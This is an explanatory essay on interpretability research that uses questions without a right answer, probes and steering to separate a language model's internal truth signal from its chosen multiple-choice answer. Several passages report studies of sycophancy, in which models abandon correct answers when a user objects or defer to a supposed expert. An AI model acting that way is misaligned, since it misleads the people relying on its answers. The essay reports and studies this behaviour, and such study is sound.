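# Why questions without a right answer help separate how a language model chooses from what it takes to be true

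## Three things a quiz answer can mean: correct, believed and chosen

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Interpretability researchers study what such a network computes on the way to its output. They like multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is a single letter. One thing they look for is the mechanism of choice, which is whatever inside the model determines that the letter will be B and not C. This is hard to isolate on an ordinary quiz because a good model mostly picks the true option, so an internal signal that tracks the choice looks nearly the same as one that tracks the truth. Questions of taste, morals or preference have no true option, so they offer a way to tell the two signals apart.

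The quiz question "Which planet orbits closest to the Sun?" has the options (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth, and the dataset marks B as right. A model can also answer with a letter when asked "Which of these two names do you prefer?" about a pair such as Emma and Ruth. But this second question is answer-free, meaning that no option is the single correct one. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) started from its wording in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* to study how models choose when nothing makes one option right.

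### Reading and pushing the activations

As a model works through a prompt, it keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream at a given token and layer as the token's input embedding (the vector the model starts from) plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. Attention blocks carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. The vector at the end of "Mercury" can therefore reflect the question and the earlier option, Venus, but not the later options, Mars and Earth.

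A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these vectors and predicts a label. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies a probe to each option separately. Writing r for the residual-stream vector at an option, the probe computes

ŷ = σ(w · r + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each dimension of the vector, and b is a constant. The logistic function σ squeezes the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b so that the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In that paper, the label is 1 for the correct option and 0 for every other option. The researchers train on 90% of ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and test on the rest.

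That makes it a truth probe. A choice probe is trained the same way, except that the label is 1 for the option the model outputs. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained one probe of each type on the same activations. How much the two probes agreed depended heavily on the dataset.

Unlike probing, which only reads a model's activations, steering adds a direction to them while the model runs, and the researcher checks whether the behaviour changes. The LessWrong post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* uses the rule x ← x + αw, where x is the residual-stream vector, w is the probe's weights and α is a strength between −8 and 8. Stronger steering made the output too incoherent to grade. Any large enough intervention disturbs a model somehow, so Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at the same level of side effects,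 measured by how much the intervention shifts the model's predictions on unrelated, neutral sentences.

### Why a good probe may have found the wrong thing

Training rewards a probe only for predicting its label, so the probe may use features unrelated to the concept. Suppose a model represents a concept along one axis, and texts with the concept sit one unit further along it than texts without. A second axis is unrelated to the concept, but its noise is the same size as the noise on the concept axis and has a correlation of 0.8 with it. The best linear classifier weights the two axes in the ratio 1 to −0.8, because subtracting the second axis cancels noise. The resulting direction is excellent for detecting the concept but imprecise for changing it, since a push along it also moves the model backwards on the unrelated axis.

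Something like this happens in real models. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family of directions running from the noise-corrected classifier to the plain difference between the average activations of the two classes. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing. So even when a probe detects the right concept, its direction need not be the best one for steering.

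A probe may also have picked up the wrong concept, or one that the model computes and then ignores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes the second possibility as a "probe causality problem", in which later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. It adds that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) starts from behaviour instead. An observer who sees an agent turn left at a junction cannot tell from the turn alone whether the agent weighed both paths, used a stored response or followed a local rule. Similarly, several internal processes could lead a model to print B on a quiz, and a probe that predicts B does not by itself show which one occurred.

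### Correct, believed, chosen

"The answer" to a quiz question can mean three things. The correct answer is the option the dataset marks as right. The believed answer is the option the model internally represents as true, even if it outputs a different one. The chosen answer is the option the model outputs. "Believed" here describes the model's representations and doesn't imply that it has a mind.

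Suppose the model answers the planet question with A, Venus. The correct answer is B, Mercury, and the chosen answer is A, but the believed answer could be either. The model may represent Venus as the innermost planet, or it may represent Mercury as the innermost and still answer A, for example because it is biased towards the first letter or because the user has insisted on Venus.

We can look up which answer is correct and which one the model chose, but we have to infer what it believes from an internal proxy, and studies use different proxies. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true from false factual statements, and they distinguish truth in this sense from correct question-answering. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) study quizzes and use a "correct answer" feature, an internal signal on an option's tokens,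 as a stand-in for what the model takes to be true. Each proxy could fail in its own way, so any claim that a model's belief and choice differ is only as reliable as the proxy behind it.

The label for the chosen answer also needs care, because the printed answer can depend on chance. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it either takes the most probable one or draws at random according to those probabilities. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that a random draw can produce a false answer even when the model strongly favoured the true one. If Mercury has 80% of the probability and Venus 20%, about one run in five prints Venus, though the model's state is the same in every run. A choice probe trained on the printed answers is therefore partly learning random noise. Using the most probable option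 as the label avoids this problem.

A write-up can easily confuse these three meanings. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* labels options by the dataset's answer key, but describes its probe as predicting which option is correct "according to the language model", which would be belief. *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* trains its probe to predict the model's final yes or no, which is a choice, but suggests that the weights represent "belief in a particular answer". Both descriptions could be right, but most of the questions involved can't test them, because the labels would have been the same whether they marked the correct, believed or chosen answer.

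### Why 95% accuracy hides the difference

If a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, a probe that identifies the correct answer perfectly will also predict the model's choice 95% of the time, even if it contains no other information about that choice. Similarly, a probe that tracks only the model's choice will identify the correct answer on 950 questions and look like a good truth probe.

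The overlap is even greater when the options are scored one by one. A thousand four-option questions contain 4,000 options. On each of the 50 errors, the truth labels and the choice labels disagree about two options, the one the dataset marks as right and the one the model picked. That is 100 labels out of 4,000, so the two probes are trained on labels that are 97.5% identical. If the researcher holds out a tenth of the questions for testing, only about five of them can be used to distinguish the probes. With a model that is 99% accurate, the correct and chosen answers differ on only ten of the thousand questions.

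Studying only the errors separates the chosen answer from the correct one, but not always from the believed one, because a model that answers wrongly may also believe the wrong option. Suppose that on 40 of the 50 errors the model represents its wrong pick as true, and that on the other 10 it represents the correct option as true but prints something else. Suppose too that it believes its answer whenever it gets one right. Belief and choice then coincide on 990 of the 1,000 questions. A probe that reads belief perfectly predicts the choice 99% of the time, more often than correctness does, and it is right on 40 of the 50 errors. A researcher who finds a direction that predicts the model's errors could easily mistake the model's representation of the facts for the mechanism of choice.

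The split of 40 and 10 is invented, and no dataset records the real one. Asking the same question several times can provide some evidence about it. Sadeghi and Becker gave models short factual questions, with "I don't know" allowed, and took one top-scoring answer and five random draws for each. When the top-scoring answer was wrong and none of the draws was correct, they called the error confident if the same wrong answer appeared in at least four draws, and uncertain if it appeared in at most two. Steering the models towards "unknown" raised abstentions by 18 to 44 percentage points on the uncertain errors, but by only 2 to 5 points on the confident ones. Errors evidently differ, and the confident ones behave much as false beliefs would. But Sadeghi and Becker caution that their categories record which answers the sampling reaches, not what the model knows.

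### Three ways to pull the answers apart

| Way | What the researcher does | Pair that it separates | What can stay tangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model's errors | Keeps only the questions that the model gets wrong | Correct from chosen | Belief and choice, wherever the model believes its wrong answer |
| Put pressure on the answer | Adds a reason to answer wrongly to questions that the model can answer | Believed from chosen | Belief and choice, if the pressure changes the belief as well |
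| Use answer-free questions | Asks for a choice where no option is true | Correct from chosen, and believed from chosen if the model represents neither option as true | Choice with whatever else marks out the winner, such as appeal, familiarity or position |

Pressure produces many disagreements between the answer a model chooses and the correct one. Goel and colleagues put 129 two-option questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, or 67 wrong answers. But the added sentence also brings new signals into the activations, such as harm detection, and a probe can learn those instead of the disagreement.

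Answer-free questions instead remove the correct answer from the data. If neither Emma nor Ruth is true, a signal for truth can't distinguish them, so a probe that still predicts the choice must be using something else. This only works if the choices follow a pattern, because a probe can't learn to predict random ones. Blumer and colleagues found a clear pattern in five models, which chose the larger of two numbers in 70% to 79% of the pairs. Researchers can ask about taste, moral dilemmas or invented facts, among other things, but these questions do not all remove the correct answer equally well.

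No single paper seems to have introduced this rationale, but parts of it appear in separate papers. *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (2022) uses a "No-Right-Answer probe", where "probe" means an altered test item, not a classifier. The probe keeps a multiple-choice question's prompt and wrong options but replaces the correct option with one from another question, so no option is right. The paper used these items to study biases in how models handle commonsense tests, not to look for an internal signal for choice.

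Marks and Tegmark's reasoning is closer to the case for questions without a right answer. They worried that a direction thought to represent truth might only track how probable a piece of text is. In their statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text, so the two are hard to tell apart, as in a quiz. They therefore added negated statements, where the correlation is −0.63. They also added nonfactual text that ends in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, so that its probability varies but nothing in it is true or false. Questions without a right answer apply the same reasoning to choice instead of probability.

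Sion had a similar problem when trying to decode, in small symbolic worlds, a path that the model had not taken. A decoder that could identify the chosen path could work out the unchosen one by elimination. Sion then built matched pairs of worlds in which the choice and the relevant candidate vectors stayed identical while the target changed. Decoding scored 0.521 on these pairs, where guessing gives 0.5. This shows that removing a shortcut from the data can leave very little signal, although it doesn't prove that the model had no representation of the other path.

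### Three accounts of how a model chooses

What answer-free questions can reveal depends on how choosing works, and there are at least three possibilities.

The simplest account is direct readout, in which the model computes a truth score for each option and outputs the letter of the option with the highest score. If this is right, truth probes and choice probes should find much the same signal, steering along that signal should change the answer, and the model's choice should differ from its belief only because of noise. On the names question, which has no right answer, the truth scores would be equal, so the model should choose at random or by something crude like the option's position. Systematic choices between the names would count against direct readout, unless the "truth" score also ranks Emma and Ruth.

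The score might stand for something broader than truth, such as how good an answer is, and then the model could use it to answer questions of both fact and taste. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because a direction trained to predict which tasks a model prefers also separates true statements from false ones. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* raises an objection to the version in which the score sits on each option's own tokens. If the options are two hands in rock-paper-scissors, the score for the first depends on the second, which the model has not yet read. The objection doesn't apply to a score that the model computes later, where it writes the answer.

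On a second account, the shared selector, truth is one input among several to a mechanism that serves every question. One can picture the score of an option as

a · truth + b · appeal + c · position + …

with the highest total winning. On the planet question the options differ sharply in truth and that term decides. On the names question it is the same for both options, so appeal or position decides. This account predicts that a truth probe will do well on the quiz and no better than chance on names, while a choice probe trained on names will carry over to planets. Steering along the truth direction should change quiz answers and leave the names alone; steering the selector's output should move both.

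Some evidence suggests that truth is not the only input to a model's answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares two directions in the model Gemma-3, one for truthfulness and one for deference to a user who objects. Steering for truthfulness raised accuracy but did little to stop the model from dropping a correct answer when the user objected. Steering against deference reduced those reversals with little effect on accuracy. These results are consistent with truth and deference feeding into the answer separately. The experiment was not designed to test whether a single selector combines them.

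The remaining possibility is that the model uses separate mechanisms for factual and subjective questions. Probes trained on either kind would then fail on the other, and steering that changes answers about planets would not change answers about names. This would be a problem for the whole method, because questions without a right answer would still isolate a mechanism of choice, but not the one the model uses to answer quizzes.

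In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) ran this kind of transfer test on sycophancy rather than lettered options. They trained separate probes to detect when a model gives in to a user on a checkable fact and on an opinion, then tested each probe on the other case. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random case of giving in above a random case of holding firm, so 0.5 is guessing. The factual probe scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Gemma-3-12B, but 0.91 and 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. The steering vectors for the two cases pointed in similar directions in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84) and in unrelated directions in Llama (−0.11).

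So a result about how Gemma handles taste and fact may not hold for Llama. A probe's failure to transfer from one dataset to the other also doesn't show that the model uses separate mechanisms for taste and fact. Baez and colleagues matched their datasets for topic, length and phrasing, but still expect that some irrelevant differences remain. A probe that had learned one of those differences would fail on the other dataset even if the model used a single mechanism for both.

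## Two probes on the same quiz: one for the correct answer, one for the model's answer

Researchers call a direction that separates true from false statements a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark looked for one in the LLaMA-2 models, using statements simple enough that the models very probably understood them, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". To find where a model stores the truth value, they ran it on this statement and on a true version with Toronto in place of Chicago. They then replaced residual-stream vectors in the Chicago run with those from the Toronto run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each replacement moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

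Vectors at three positions mattered: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the point where the model writes its verdict. Marks and Tegmark studied the vectors at the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole claim but has not started to answer. True and false statements on one topic separated clearly there, but the direction of separation sometimes differed between topics. Statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some models may represent something less abstract than truth, such as a close association between two words, which "Beijing" and "China" have whether or not the sentence contains "not".

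### A search without labels

All of this work needs labels, and labels come from people. A probe trained on them may therefore learn what people know and not what the model represents as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) had proposed a way round this, called contrast-consistent search. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

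[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second term penalizes giving both texts a probability of 0.5, which would also make the first term zero. It is 0.25 in that case, but only 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

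Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the method's conditions. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. That is the lowest loss possible, even though the probe carries no information about cats or mammals.

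The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took film reviews, which the search normally sorts well into positive and negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as chance, and in many training runs the probe identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, they added the line "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite, and the probes then detected Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. They conclude that these methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. On a quiz, that feature could easily be the answer the model is about to write.

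### One truth direction or many

Later studies returned to labeled data and disagreed about how general the resulting directions are. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple statements and found that they carried over well to logical variations and short question-answering. But it warns that the probes likely capture a mixture of fact and widely accepted belief, and it leaves open whether models use the directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared seven datasets and found directions mostly at right angles to one another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), which varies the difficulty of statements within a fixed subject, cites other studies that found truth probes more fragile than earlier work assumed.

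In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are right. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on any one kind worked on the others, but these probes failed on a dataset of sycophantic answers, in which the model first gave one answer and then switched to the one that a supposed expert preferred. Their AUC on that dataset was about 0.55, barely above guessing. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists even though training on one kind of truth doesn't find it.

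The steering results matter more for the question of choice. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers, but steering along the general direction slightly lowered performance. The most general truth signal in the model may therefore play no part in producing its answers. The sycophancy result is awkward too, because a probe for belief ought to be most useful in those cases, where the believed and chosen answers seem to differ.

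### Two probes on one activation

Park and colleagues train a truth probe and a choice probe on the same quiz, which none of these studies does. They give the model a question with k lettered or numbered options and an opening such as "The correct answer is (", then record the residual-stream vector at the last token, just before the model outputs an option. Each probe computes k scores from this vector, one per option, and a softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. They train the truth probe to predict the position of the correct option and the choice probe to predict the position of the option to which the model gives the highest probability.

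Because the labels are positions, a model that tends to pick a particular position, such as the first, could distort the comparison. Park and colleagues therefore present every question with its options in several orders. They also try 32 prompt formats and keep the one that spreads the model's answers most evenly over the positions.

They measure the gap between truth probe and model in two ways. Agreement is the share of questions on which the probe's top option is also the model's. Divergence compares the full sets of probabilities:

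KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the model's probability for option i and qᵢ is the probe's. If the model gives four options 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the probe gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the top option is the same but the divergence is 0.21 with natural logarithms. If the probe instead puts its 0.7 on the second option, the divergence is 1.17. These are the results for the model Qwen 2.5 7B:

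| Dataset | Options | Model's accuracy | Truth probe's accuracy | Agreement | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 3 | 90.9% | 90.9% | 98.5% | 0.55 |
| MMLU STEM (exam questions) | 4 | 65.2% | 65.4% | 89.7% | 0.70 |
| GSM8K (word problems in arithmetic) | 4 | 47.8% | 50.3% | 60.3% | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 4 | 58.8% | 80.1% | 61.8% | 1.01 |

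Agreement is a more useful measure here than divergence. Divergence can be compared only between datasets with the same number of options, so the ARC-Challenge figure can't be compared with the others. Divergence also reflects both confidence and choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is lower on GSM8K than on the social-science part of MMLU (0.35 versus 0.47), even though agreement is also much lower on GSM8K (53.7% versus 90.5%).

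### Why one dataset separates the probes and the other doesn't

On ARC-Challenge, the truth probe and the model disagree on 1.5% of the test items, or roughly 105 out of 7,032. The model is wrong on 9.1%, so the probe must repeat the model's wrong answer on most of these items, even though its training labels were the correct answers. Because the two are equally accurate, the probe can be right and the model wrong in at most half of their disagreements, which is about 8% of the model's errors.

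The probe may be detecting either the model's mistaken beliefs or the answer the model is about to choose. Results on ARC-Challenge can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict 90.9% accuracy and near-total agreement.

On TruthfulQA, by contrast, a probe that read only the model's choice would be right 58.8% of the time, while the truth probe is right 80.1% of the time. Given the accuracies and the agreement, the truth probe picks the correct option on between 52% and 72% of the questions that the model gets wrong. It must be using information that the model's final choice doesn't contain.

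Low agreement alone would not show this. On GSM8K the truth probe and the model disagree about as often as on TruthfulQA, but the probe is only 2.5 points more accurate than the model. For nearly every question that the probe gets right and the model gets wrong, there is another where the reverse is true. The same pattern would appear if both were guessing poorly, which is plausible because the model has to answer these arithmetic problems without writing out any working.

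The probes' weights also differ. Each probe's k weight vectors span a small subspace of the residual stream. Park and colleagues measured the average angle between the truth subspace and the choice subspace on the three datasets with the lowest agreement. It was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and nearly 90 in the late ones. Two random subspaces would be about 88.7 degrees apart. Vectors projected onto the two subspaces still resembled each other more than chance would predict, so the signals are related even where the subspaces are almost perpendicular.

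### Writing the truth probe's answer into the choice

Park and colleagues then tested whether they could make the model give the truth probe's answer. Their intervention, KAPPA, treats each probe's scores as coordinates. The model's vector has k coordinates in the choice subspace, which say which option it is about to pick, and k coordinates in the truth subspace. KAPPA moves the vector by the shortest distance that makes the choice coordinates equal to the truth coordinates:

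h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(t − c).

h is the original vector, the columns of W are the choice probe's weights, c holds the choice scores, and t holds the truth scores. t − c is the correction needed, W converts it into a change in h, and (WᵀW)⁻¹ adjusts for overlap between the options' directions. The component of h perpendicular to the choice subspace stays the same.

In a two-dimensional example, a positive score means option A and a negative score means B. The choice probe's weights are (1, 0), the truth probe's are (0.6, 0.8), and the model's vector is (2, −4). The choice score is 2, so the model is about to answer A. The truth score is 1.2 − 3.2 = −2, which favours B. KAPPA moves the vector to (−2, −4), so the choice score becomes −2, matching the original truth score, and the model answers B.

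The experiments, however, used a target of 30 times the truth score when changing one layer and 10 times when changing several. In the example, the single-layer version would move the vector to (−60, −4). This is still the smallest shift that reaches the target.

KAPPA raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 58.8% to 64.1% in Qwen and from 56.7% to 73.5% in Llama, in each case with the best of three settings for the number of layers. This recovered about a quarter of the truth probe's advantage in Qwen and most of it in Llama. Ordinary steering along the difference between average activations reached 61.1% in Qwen and 62.3% in Llama. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA in its own words, without seeing the options, KAPPA raised its accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

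These gains are good evidence that the choice subspace affects the model's output, but weaker evidence about knowledge, because KAPPA passes on the truth probe's answer whether it is right or wrong. With Qwen3 14B on GSM8K, the truth probe was less accurate (56.6%) than the model (63.5%). Applying KAPPA at one layer raised the model's agreement with the probe from 63.5% to 73.8% and lowered its accuracy to 53.0%.

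### Does the model know what the truth probe finds?

Park and colleagues interpret the gap on TruthfulQA as evidence that the model has knowledge it fails to use. But the truth probe is trained on the benchmark's answer key, so it can also learn the habits of the people who wrote the benchmark.

TruthfulQA has a well-known pattern of this kind. Its original multiple-choice form lists one correct answer with four or five wrong ones. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, explain that many reference answers are paraphrases of each other because the benchmark's makers first wrote them for grading free-form answers. For example, a question about swallowed chewing gum might have the options "It stays in your stomach for seven years", "It takes seven years to digest", "Your body holds on to it for years" and "It passes through you". Three options repeat one misconception,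 so a reader who knows nothing about digestion could pick the odd one out and probably be correct. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules of this type could in theory reach 79.6% with the question hidden.

Qwen's truth probe scored 80.1%. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Park and colleagues cut longer answer lists down to the correct answer and three randomly chosen wrong ones. This reduces the number of paraphrases but doesn't eliminate them. Still, a score near 80% on this benchmark doesn't by itself show factual knowledge.

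Evans, Chua and Lin found little evidence that models exploit the pattern. If the extra wrong options gave the answer away, capable models should do better with them than without, but nearly all models scored higher on a new version with just one correct and one incorrect answer. This suggests that the pattern doesn't inflate the models' scores, but it is much weaker evidence that a probe ignores the pattern, because a probe trains directly on the answer key.

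Fine-tuning can make a model much better at picking the correct answer from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave Qwen3-4B only the options from MMLU-Pro, which has ten per question. It scored 23% when prompted and 41% after they fine-tuned it on answer keys. The same fine-tuning, again without the questions, reached 83% on the new two-option TruthfulQA and 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. So the dataset with the largest gap between truth probe and model is also one where the options alone reveal a lot about the correct answer.

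Some of these clues are very shallow. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) separated true from false answers in the two-option version with 68.9% accuracy, using six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. That is partly to be expected in a benchmark about misconceptions, where "No" is often the right reply.

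Namjoo and colleagues also showed that probes pick up these clues. They trained linear classifiers on nine models' encodings of TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the wording typical of true ones. Five of the nine classifiers scored below 50%. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% on these pairs, but 63.4% on pairs not written to mislead it. Training it on a subset of TruthfulQA that lacked most of the wording clues raised its score on the misleading pairs to 45.0%. These classifiers were applied to answers outside a lettered quiz, so we can't infer from their failures how much of Qwen's 21.3-point gap comes from shortcuts. Training Park and colleagues' truth probe on prompts with the question deleted would give a direct estimate.

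A similar worry applies to the bias benchmark BBQ, where "undetermined" is the correct answer to about half of the questions. Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the truth probes chose it in 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that a preference for definite answers overrides the model's knowledge. But a probe could learn from the labels alone that "undetermined" is often correct, even if the model doesn't represent it as correct for any particular question.

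Two of their results are evidence against a pure shortcut. KAPPA made a small gain on free-form answers, where the model sees no options to compare, and the TruthfulQA probes also improved agreement on BBQ's age questions by 5.7 points. Neither result is conclusive, because a general push towards cautious answers would help on both benchmarks.

### Training only where the model knows the answer

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) avoid several of these problems in *Inside-Out*. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. The score can be external, such as the probability that the model generates the answer, or internal, such as the output of a probe. If the internal score ranks answers better than every external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

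One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's generation probabilities put "BMW" first and ranked the correct answer higher in only three of the eight pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

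If researchers make up the wrong answers in the probe's training data, the probe may learn only which answers the model assigns low probability. If they use the model's own right and wrong answers, the right ones come mostly from questions it knows and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't, so the probe may learn whether the model knows the topic. To avoid both problems, Gekhman and colleagues use what they call knowledge-aware probing. They keep only questions for which the model's most likely answer is correct, use that answer as the positive example, and sample from the same model until it produces a wrong answer to use as the negative. They chose this procedure on theoretical grounds and did not test whether either problem occurred in their setting.

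In this training set, the correct answer is always the model's own first choice, an even greater overlap than on ARC-Challenge. The test questions separate the two, because the models' first choice was correct on only about 21% of them. A probe that had learned to recognise the model's preferred answer would do no better on these questions than the generation probabilities. The actual probe did better in all 12 combinations of three models and four types of fact, and its knowledge score was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method. On 7.2% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

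The questions ask for spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, which are hard to guess from the wording, and the wrong candidates come from the model itself. That leaves less room for quirks such as one answer standing out from the rest, though some may remain. The positive training examples match a database's spelling exactly, while the negatives come from very random sampling, so the probe could have learned to favour tidy names. When the correct answer was missing from the samples, the researchers added it in the database's spelling, which such a probe would favour.

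The size of the gap also depends on the external score used for comparison. Gekhman and colleagues got the best external results by showing the model a proposed answer and asking whether it was correct. Against that baseline, the probe's advantage averaged 57% in Gemma but only 14% in Llama. When Llama is asked to check an answer, its output shows much of what looks hidden when it generates one.

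## How a model turns the options into a letter

A probe can show that a model's activations contain the right option, but not how the model gets from there to printing "B". On a lettered quiz, the model has to pick an option and then find its letter. Researchers call this second step symbol binding, and a model can fail at it even when it has some information about the answer. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) scored Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU in two ways. The 7-billion-parameter model got 32% when scored by the probabilities of the answers' texts, but 26%, close to chance, when scored by the probabilities of the letters. The 70-billion-parameter model got 65% by text and 68% by letter.

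### Heads that copy the letter

Information moves between tokens through attention heads. Chinchilla 70B has 64 of them in each of its 80 layers. A head working at the last token computes a query vector q from that token and a key vector k from every token so far. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight it gives to token j is

exp(q · kⱼ) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ).

The head then adds information from each of these tokens to the residual stream, in proportion to the token's weight. Researchers say that it "attends" to the tokens with the largest weights. If the products q · k for four options are 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first option gets 87% of the weight that falls on the four, so most of what the head copies from the options comes from the first. A head can therefore compare options that earlier layers have scored separately.

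Lieberum and colleagues looked for the parts of Chinchilla 70B that directly raise the probability of the correct letter. Just 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward blocks) accounted for 80% of the positive effect. The most interesting heads, which they named correct letter heads, attend from the last token to the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output.

The letter B comes before the text of option B, so the vector at the letter can't reflect that text. The model has therefore probably found the right option in some other way before the correct letter heads look up its letter. Lieberum and colleagues traced part of this process to "content gatherers", heads that carry information from the text of the correct option to the last token. The correct letter heads then seem to search for something like "the Nth item in a list". This explanation worked only partly.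 When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the simplified version of the heads recovered a third to a half of the loss in performance, and with the numbers 1 to 4 the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found similar mechanisms in three smaller open models. Like Marks and Tegmark with the Chicago and Toronto statements, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Their two prompts contained the same question with the options in a different order. In Olmo 7B Instruct, copying the last token's vector at layer 24 was enough to switch the answer, and a single attention head in that layer was responsible. The same layer mattered for commonsense questions and for a trivial task, "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" When the researchers labelled the options Q, Z,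 R and X, Olmo first favoured A to D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right letters only at layer 29.

The last steps therefore look much the same whether the question is hard or trivial. But neither study explains how the model selects an option. Lieberum and colleagues left the retrieval of knowledge to future work, and the corn question contains its answer.

### First the option, then the letter

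Both studies focused on the last token, where the model may already have chosen an answer. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt looked at earlier positions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy and 100 colour questions. They reworded the colour questions to "This object is white. What color is this object?" so that the model couldn't rely on what it knows about corn or bananas.

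Their per-option probe reads the vector at the line break that ends each option. It is weak in early layers, improves through the middle ones and stays strong to the last layer. The probe trained on ARC-Easy also ranked the correct colour first on every colour question without retraining, at layers 12 to 27 in Llama and 20 to 35 in Qwen. So by the end of each option, the model's activations contain something like a score for that option.

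A second probe predicts which of the four options the model will choose. It reads the tokens after the last option, which are the line break, the word "Answer", the colon and the opening bracket before the model's letter. At the line break, the probe can predict the choice starting in the middle layers. At the answer tokens, it can do so only in later layers, but often almost perfectly.

On an ordinary quiz, B is always the second option, so this probe could be detecting either the letter or the position. Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the answer texts in order, as in (C) Venus, (A) Mercury, (D) Mars, (B) Earth. The correct option is still second, but its letter is now A. At the line break, the probe still predicted the correct position in the middle layers but failed to predict the letter in any layer. Near the output, it predicted the letter but not the position. Wong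 and colleagues conclude that the model first selects an option and later converts it into a letter.

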